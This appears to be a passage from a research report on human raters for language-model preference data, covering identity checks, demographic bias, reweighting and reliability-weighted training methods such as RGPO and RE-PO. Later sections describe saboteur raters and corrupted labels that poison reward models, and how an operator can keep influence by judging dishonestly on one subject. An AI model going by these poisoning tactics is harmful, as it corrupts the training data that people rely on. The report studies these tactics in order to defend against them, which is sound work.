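Groups can differ widely in their preferences even when group membership is a weak predictor of an individual rater's choice. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer response X. Always guessing X would be right 55% of the time, and guessing each group's majority preference would raise that to 65%. Group membership explains only 9% of the variation in choices, yet a pool drawn entirely from one group would misstate the overall preference by 15 percentage points.

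Demographics therefore predict an individual rater's answers poorly, but a pool's demographic make-up can still affect its average answer. The effect is largest on questions that divide demographic groups.

### How seldom researchers describe their raters

Readers of a published dataset usually cannot check who its raters were. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. They found the papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so their sample probably over-represents papers that describe their raters well.

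| Trait of the raters | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting has improved, but more than nine in ten recent tasks still don't report the raters' ages. Raters' politics are almost never reported, though they correlated more strongly than race with the ratings of anti-Black posts. The recorded rate for education is much higher, at 47%, but the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts. Papers on subjective and social topics describe raters' backgrounds somewhat more often than other papers do.

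Not every task needs this information. For example, researchers don't need to know people's politics to have them mark the verbs in a sentence. Some researchers may also have collected this information but kept it private.

Researchers settled disagreements by a weighted vote in only five of the 2,667 tasks in the same review, which suggests that reliability weights are rare in published work. The review covers academic papers, however, and AI companies may work differently.

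If a platform introduced an identity check halfway through data collection and the make-up of the rater pool changed, readers could not tell from most papers.

### Who fails, refuses or never reaches the check

Document checks exclude people who have no official proof of identity. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that there were about 850 million of them. Many also lack the internet access or bank account that paid rating work requires, so people without documents presumably make up a smaller share of would-be raters than of the world's population. No published figure for a rater pool appears to exist.

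Others have a valid document but fail the selfie comparison. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products of this kind on 3,991 people in 2024. One rejected about 10% of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants. A platform's choice of product can determine which honest raters it loses.

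Searching for duplicate accounts creates a different error, in which the system mistakes a new person for someone already enrolled. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition algorithms in 2019, the rate of these false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of failing to recognize the same person usually differed by a factor of less than three. If false matches block 1% of honest newcomers from one group, a group with ten times the false match rate per comparison will have nearly 10% blocked. These figures are for face recognition, and the differences may not be the same for iris scans.

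Some people could pass verification but refuse it. A rater may not want a labelling company to hold a scan of their face, particularly for a job that might last a week. The complaints that noyb filed over Outlier's biometric checks show that some people object, but not how many leave. A platform could count the active raters who stop working when a check first appears, but it would have to separate honest people who refused from operators who could not produce a matching face, because both look like accounts that never completed the check.

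Where people live can exclude them, whatever documents they have. Kenya suspended enrolment in Worldcoin (now World) in August 2023, and data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered the company to stop collecting biometric data in 2024. Such orders can be temporary, but while one is in force, a platform that accepts only World's iris-based proof cannot recruit anyone there who has not already enrolled. Scale AI has also shut out Kenyan raters. An honest, skilled rater in such a country may have no legitimate way to join these platforms, even if willing to take any test.

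### Workers suspended by mistake

Workers who pass a check can still lose access later. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) describes how Mechanical Turk suspends accounts that appear to break its rule of one login per person. Amazon suspended a mother and son who worked from the same house. They shared an internet address, so Amazon's software treated them as one person trying to take the same study twice.

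Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for Mechanical Turk workers, took the case to an Amazon manager, who restored the accounts. Amazon gave the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. Other workers have lost access to wages already in their accounts.

Proof of personhood could have prevented this mistake. If mother and son had each presented a credential, Amazon would not have needed to guess from their internet address. One of the better arguments for verification is that people who share a home, library or café would no longer look like cheats.

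Irani also describes Indian workers who could not get their own accounts and shared one, working around the clock and dividing the wages. Amazon treats this as a violation, and it does make the account's record unreliable. But Amazon helped cause the problem by refusing applicants without explanation. A stricter check would stop the sharing but would not give any of these workers an account.

Irani thinks Amazon has little financial reason to be careful about suspending workers, because it has more willing workers than it needs, whereas wrongly blocking a shopper loses it a sale. Irani suggests that platforms use past earnings to estimate the wages a worker lost during a mistaken suspension, repay those wages, and compensate the worker for distress and the time spent contesting the suspension.

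These are individual cases, and Irani does not estimate how common they are. Even a low error rate adds up when a platform repeats its checks, as it must to catch account renting. If a weekly face check wrongly fails an honest rater 0.5% of the time, and each failure is independent, 23% of honest raters will fail at least once in a year. But the same people will probably fail repeatedly, so fewer raters will be affected, and those few may be unable to keep working. A second attempt or a human review would let many of them continue.

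### How unequal completion shifts the result

Losing some honest raters does not necessarily bias the data. If a check removed a random tenth of every group, the developer would have fewer judgments but the same average. Bias arises when completion rates and preferences both differ between groups, as in this example:

| | Share of population | Prefer X | Complete verification | Share of verified pool |
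|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Second group | 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the population, 55% prefer X. In the verified pool, the figure is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. The 3-point error is the 30-point difference between the groups' preferences multiplied by the first group's excess share of the pool, 10 percentage points. If the groups' preferences differed by only 5 points, the error would be half a point.

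An error of three points raises the Bradley-Terry reward gap from 0.20 to 0.32. It can also reverse a close decision. If Black and White raters had equal shares of a pool, about 53% would call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe. If White raters completed verification at the first group's rate and Black raters at the second's, the figure would fall to about 49%, and a majority vote would no longer count the conversation as unsafe. (The completion rates are invented, but the ratings are real.)

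The usual correction is reweighting. The developer multiplies each judgment by the population share of its rater's group divided by that group's share of the pool. The weights here are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the first group and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the second, which bring the result back to 55%. Reweighting loses little precision in this case, since 1,000 judgments weighted this way are about as informative as 960 unweighted ones.

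Reweighting works only if the people who verify have the same preferences, on average, as the rest of their group. In the next table, the second group's overall preference stays at 40%, but its members divide differently in each row. The true answer is always 55%.

| Verified members of the second group who prefer X | Unverified members who prefer X | Result before reweighting | Result after reweighting |
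|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 58% | 55% |
| 45% | 32.5% | 60% | 57.5% |
| 30% | 55% | 54% | 50% |

Reweighting halves the error in the second row. In the third, it increases the error from one point to five because it gives more influence to people who are atypical of their group.

People who trust institutions may be more willing to submit to a face scan, and that trust could also affect how they judge a chatbot's answer about politics or medicine. If raters' attitudes affect their ratings more than their demographics do, as Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts, matching the rater pool to the census will leave part of the bias in place.

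Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the 4,309 raters of one dataset into halves with similar demographics and analyzed each half separately. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. Some of the others may have disappeared because each half had less data, but even a pool with the right demographics can show patterns that another such pool would not.

A platform that already has ratings can test the assumption behind reweighting when it introduces a check, by comparing the past judgments of raters who later completed it with those of raters from the same group who did not. It should first exclude accounts it has other reasons to consider fraudulent, since their votes don't show how the honest people who left would judge. If the two sets of judgments agree, reweighting is reasonable.

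### Anonymity against representativeness

To reweight, a developer has to know each rater's group, which a personhood credential is meant to hide. If the second group completed verification less often, the pool would be biased and the developer would have no way to detect it.

This makes the most anonymous credential a poor fit for some of the work that most needs unique raters. Raters who stand for a community, or have authority in Coyne's sense, must be both unique and representative. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a comparison of 28 models, researchers recruited 23,404 people through Prolific in 22 strata based on location, age, ethnicity and politics. They could not have filled those strata if Prolific had known only that each participant was a person.

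The developer could ask raters about themselves. This is cheap, and people have little reason to lie when nothing depends on the answer. In DICES, raters gave their demographic details in an optional form after finishing the work. But when a project pays nurses more, or is open only to residents of Norway, people can earn money by lying.

Raters who lie about themselves especially distort the data on rare groups. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 raters are nurses, and 3% of the other 980 pretend to be. Those 29 impostors would make up about 60% of the "nurses", even though 97% of the other raters told the truth. Chandler and Paolacci found in 2017 that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers misrepresented themselves to qualify for studies. There are also honest mistakes, and some PRISM participants' Prolific profiles were outdated or wrong. A developer that reweights ratings by invented traits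 will give extra influence to the people who lied.

Selective disclosure lets a platform verify some of a rater's traits without seeing the rest. The issuer signs a set of facts from the rater's documents, such as date of birth and nationality, and ties them to the secret number behind the credential. When a project needs to know a rater's age group, the rater's phone proves that the date of birth falls within a range without revealing the date itself. The platform learns only that the pseudonym belongs to someone aged, for example, 35 to 54. Because the proof uses the same secret as the pseudonym, a rater cannot simply attach a friend's age to their own account.

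This solves much of the problem for age and nationality. It is less useful for traits that official documents do not record, such as political views and, in many countries, ethnicity. A passport shows nationality but not residence, so it cannot prove that a Kenyan citizen lives in Italy. For such traits, developers would still have to rely on self-reports or find another issuer that can confirm them.

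Facts that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. If a platform records 50 countries, six age bands, two genders and four levels of education, there are 2,400 possible combinations. A pool of 10,000 raters would average about four people per combination, and many raters would have one that nobody else shared. In an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic traits helped mainly with raters whose combination was unique, because the combination worked like an ID number.

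Raters could prevent a platform from combining the facts they disclose by using a different pseudonym for each project, revealing their age in one and their country in another. But reliability records and bans would then not carry over between projects, just as they do not between vendors. A platform that keeps lasting records will therefore learn more about the same person with each disclosure.

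Coarse categories are a reasonable compromise. A developer that expects answers to differ by age can ask raters for one of three age bands and nothing else. Raters who decline to disclose could still work on questions with a factual answer, where representativeness matters less. These steps still leave out people who could not or would not verify. To learn what they think, a developer has to recruit some of them another way, such as through community organizations that can confirm in person that each participant is real.

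## Training experiments with reliability-weighted preference data

Two research teams have trained language models on the same human preference data with and without reliability weights. The models trained with weights usually scored higher on general tests of helpfulness. These gains may not have come from identifying the better raters, because both methods also change the training data in ways that don't depend on who the raters are.

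### How RGPO weights each pair

Huang and colleagues applied their five-step method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), to the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons.

1. **Votes.** Reduce each rater's judgment of a pair to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.
2. **Reliability.** Use the Dawid-Skene method to estimate how often each rater recognizes each of the three cases. The average of these rates is the rater's reliability. A rater who is right on 80% of pairs where A is better, 70% where B is better and 30% of true ties has a reliability of 0.60.
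3. **Label.** Choose the most probable label for each pair. If it is a tie, drop the pair.
4. **Agreement.** Add up the reliability of the raters on each side, ignoring those who voted for a tie. If *P* is one side's share of the total, the agreement is *s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*). This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
5. **Weight.** Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(1 + tanh(*s*/λ)), where λ is normally 1.

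The reliability score partly measures how willing a rater is to call a tie. A rater who never calls a tie can score at most 0.67, even if they always pick the better response when there is one. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65.

The formula in step 5 also produces a narrow range of weights. Each MultiPref pair has four raters, and most raters' reliability lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Votes | Reliability of the raters | Weight |
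|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | Any | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | Majority 0.8, dissenter 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 3 to 1 | All equal | 0.59 |
| 3 to 1 | Majority 0.5, dissenter 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 2 to 2 | All equal | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues say contested pairs get minimal weight, but an evenly split pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. The weight depends even less on who cast the votes. Raters' reliability affects training mainly through step 3, where it helps decide which response wins and which pairs are dropped.

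### Results on two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges the trained model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 difficult questions. The table shows win rates for the models trained with DPO.

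| Model and data | Test | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.28 | 35.55 | 38.30 |
| Llama, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.12 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| Qwen, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.28 | 28.78 | 31.82 |
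| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.12 | 44.34 | 46.42 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

They also tried RGPO with two variants of DPO, SimPO and IPO, and reported AlpacaEval scores without length control. Of the 36 scores in total, 32 rose and four fell. All four decreases were with Qwen, and none was larger than 1.1 points. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

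SimPO's large gains with RGPO partly reflect how badly it did without it. Ordinary SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's win rate, measured without length control, from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO brought it back to 25.6%, still lower than before training. Qwen trained with DPO on HelpSteer2 also ended below its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, with or without RGPO. In both cases, RGPO only reduced the harm from training on HelpSteer2.

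### How much of the gain comes from dropping contested pairs

Huang and colleagues tested parts of RGPO separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Both (full RGPO) | 38.30 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary DPO without labels that raters were unsure of | 36.08 | 45.2 |

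The inferred labels alone provide about 70% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 59% on Arena-Hard. The agreement weights produce almost no gain by themselves, though they seem to add a little when combined with the inferred labels.

But the inferred labels also shrink the dataset. When every rater counts equally, 12% of MultiPref comparisons come out as ties. Under RGPO it is 29%, and in HelpSteer2 the share rises from 12% to 32%. Both versions exclude ties from training, so RGPO trains on 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. (Huang and colleagues credit the method with making training more efficient. Each pass through the data took about 19% less time, which is what one would expect from 19% fewer pairs.)

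They interpret the extra ties as ambiguous cases where raters disagreed. If so, part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs, which a developer could do without knowing anything about the raters. A fair test would drop the same number of pairs, starting with those whose raw votes split most evenly, and run ordinary DPO on the rest.

The comparison with confidence filtering doesn't settle this. MultiPref's raters said how sure they were of each judgment, and the filter removed the labels they marked "not confident" or "random guess". These were only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (about 4%), but removing them improved the Arena-Hard score about half as much as RGPO did.

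Results with other weighting formulas suggest that chance also plays a large part. When Huang and colleagues used the agreement score *s* directly as the weight, a 3-to-1 vote counted only about a fifth as much as a unanimous one. The length-controlled score was 35.54%, the same as with ordinary DPO, so the inferred labels no longer helped. The researchers think the smaller weights made the training signal too weak.

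The RGPO experiments also varied λ. At λ = 2.5, the weights run from 0.50 to 0.69, and at λ = 3 from 0.50 to 0.66, so the two settings weight the data almost identically. Yet the length-controlled score was 36.40% at 2.5 and 39.08% at 3, a difference nearly as large as RGPO's gain over ordinary DPO. The training settings list a single random seed, so the significance tests do not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

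A higher score on these benchmarks would not show that minority views had survived, because the judge gives one verdict per answer and does not record how different groups of people would have chosen. If a model no longer reflected the view of the 30% who disliked a joke about religion, its score might stay the same or even rise. The judge is also a language model, so its preferences may match those of raters who copy a chatbot's choices. Giving those raters more weight could therefore raise the score while making the data less representative of human judgment.

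### Who counts as a rater in these datasets

Unlike MultiPref, HelpSteer2 does not identify each rater by a number, so Huang and colleagues treated all the scores in each column as one person's. This gave them six "raters" with reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. They argue that the columns capture real differences because some contain consistently higher scores than others, but those differences may not come from the people. Some pairs in HelpSteer2 have more ratings than others, so the later columns cover only some of the pairs, and those may have been harder to judge. RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore not evidence that knowing who gave each rating helps.

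In MultiPref, most of the raters with reliabilities below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a new rater can look unreliable by chance. Someone who splits their work among five accounts also produces five short records instead of one long one. Limiting each person to one account would therefore make the estimates more accurate, even if every rater were honest.

Four raters may also provide less evidence than four independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that shared working conditions may make raters' judgments correlated and so reduce the effective sample size. If any two raters' judgments had a correlation of 0.3 for this reason, four raters would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. RGPO would still give their unanimous votes full weight.

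### RE-PO and agreement with the model

RGPO needs several raters for each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this by comparing each label with the current opinion of the model in training. If the model thinks the rater's choice is right with probability *p*, and the rater's reliability is η, the method's confidence in the label is

confidence = *p*η / (*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η))

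Training then pulls the model's own probability towards this confidence. Suppose the model gives a rater's choice a 20% chance of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the confidence is 69%, so the label pulls the model strongly towards the rater's choice. If the reliability is 0.6, the confidence is only 27%, so the pull is slight. The pull reverses only if the reliability is below 0.5. The method then updates each rater's reliability towards the average confidence in their recent labels.

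Some of the labels to which the method gives low confidence are plain mistakes. One label, with a confidence of 0.04, was for a prompt that called for a single number from 1 to 14. The response marked as better gave the number and then a long series of unrelated examples, while the other gave the number and one line of explanation.

Cao and colleagues used length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores to compare ordinary DPO with DPO using their method. Besides MultiPref, they used two datasets that do not record who made each choice, and treated all the labels in each as if they came from one rater.

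| Model | Data | Ordinary DPO | With RE-PO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MultiPref, 227 raters | 36.7 | 41.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MultiPref, 227 raters | 28.8 | 31.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | One imaginary rater | 40.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | One imaginary rater | 28.5 | 35.5 | 7.0 |

The MultiPref gains were nearly as large when a different language model acted as judge, so they aren't specific to one judge. But the gains without rater identities were just as large on average, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discounting individual labels, whoever made them. Running the method on MultiPref with rater identities removed would show how much the identities add.

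The seven-point gain also depends on well-chosen settings. Cao and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for Mistral and used the best in their main results. The other seven produced gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points on the same test.

Using the model as the standard is risky when developers buy human judgments to correct the model. A rater who keeps pointing out the same real fault will at first look unreliable because the model doesn't yet detect it, while one who submits a similar chatbot's choices will look excellent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned. In their check, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones as they added errors to the labels, but they had defined true reliability as agreement with GPT-4o.

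### Raters who are consistently wrong

Corrupting even a small share of preference labels can substantially change the reward model trained on them, as *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found for safety. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which raising the rate of random labeling errors by ten percentage points could lower a model's win rate by tens of points.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by Hosseini and colleagues, gives each rater a trust value that can be negative. They tested how well this protects a trained system, using simulated robots and computer programs as the raters. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters always preferred the worse attempt. A standard method that trusted all four equally almost never succeeded. With trust values, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for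 a robot trained on the true goal. When that rater answered at random instead, every method learned something and the gap was smaller.

The method works by following the majority of raters at the start of training. In a simpler simulation with three reliable raters and one saboteur, it learned the right goal in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three saboteurs, it learned the opposite goal every time. When the reward model began with large random scores, the method learned the right goal in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable raters out of four.

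Every rater in that simulation made the same number of comparisons, so the majority was in effect a majority of accounts. If six honest raters had one account each and a saboteur had eight, the method would trust the saboteur's accounts and invert the honest raters' judgments. Using proof of personhood to limit each person to one account would give the weighting the honest majority it needs, six to one. The method could then get useful information from the saboteur's judgments by inverting them.

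A single trust value per rater also fails to limit an operator who judges dishonestly on only one subject. Honest judgments on most other subjects keep the operator's trust value high, so the operator has full influence on that one. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work. RGPO and RE-PO have the same problem because they also keep one reliability score per rater.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use nearly the same formula for people who compare items. Their algorithm alternates between scoring the items and scoring the raters, and needs no test questions. A rater's score rises each time they choose the item that currently ranks higher and falls each time they choose the lower one. They report that the algorithm strongly resists both spam raters and saboteurs. But because it ranks a fixed set of items, it suits a chatbot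 leaderboard better than training a model that must judge new responses.

### Training on disagreement

These methods treat a rater who often disagrees as a source of error. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests what happens when raters disagree because their preferences differ. In simulated control tasks, it increased the number of raters from 10 to 100, each with their own preferences, while keeping the total number of comparisons constant. A method that filters out suspicious labels did notably worse as the number of raters grew, because its filter is designed to detect corrupted labels and these were sincere. A model with several components, each able to learn a different kind of preference, was almost unaffected.

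To study disagreement among raters, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Raters of the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings: all of them, the majority vote, only the unanimous ones, the first rater's score, and the average.

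Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. RGPO, by contrast, did better after discarding contested pairs. But the 1,761 responses had 5,475 ratings, so keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as the majority vote could supply. The extra data may explain part of the difference, just as the missing pairs may explain part of RGPO's gain. The first experiment also tested toxicity on a single sensitive topic, while RGPO's tested general helpfulness.

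Ali and colleagues also trained pairs of models on equal numbers of ratings, with one model in each pair learning from women, liberals or White participants and the other from men, conservatives or Black participants, respectively. The two models in each pair differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. The make-up of a rater pool can therefore affect the finished model as well as the average rating. A verification check would usually have a much smaller effect, because it changes the proportions of groups in the pool rather than replacing one group with another. If the effect is proportional, raising one group's share from 50% to 60% would move the result by about a tenth of these differences, or up to half a percentage point.

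### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers can also seek reliable judgments by paying experts, and MultiPref is well suited to testing this approach. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four raters for each pair had a graduate degree in a relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. A developer could train one model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. No such comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *ResponseRank* picks one of the four labels at random for each pair, to imitate the data that developers usually have.

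Researchers could also use MultiPref to check reliability scores with little extra work. If RGPO's scores measure competence, experts should score higher than crowdworkers on questions in their own field. If the two groups score alike, the method may be measuring how conventional a rater's choices are.

### The missing experiment on verification

No published experiment appears to have varied identity verification or proof of personhood and then compared the resulting models. RGPO and RE-PO change how a developer uses labels after collecting them, whereas an identity or personhood check changes who supplies the labels and perhaps how those people work.

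A platform could run the experiment by requiring the personhood check for a randomly chosen half of its applicants. Both halves would judge the same pairs, and the developer would train the same model on an equal number of labels from each half. Because RGPO's scores varied so much between similar settings, the developer would have to repeat the training. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would need about nine runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. This estimate does not account for chance differences between the raters in the two groups.

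Benchmarks that use a model as judge would not be enough to compare the two models. The developer should also ask a separate sample of people to compare the models' answers, including people who could not or would not pass the personhood check.
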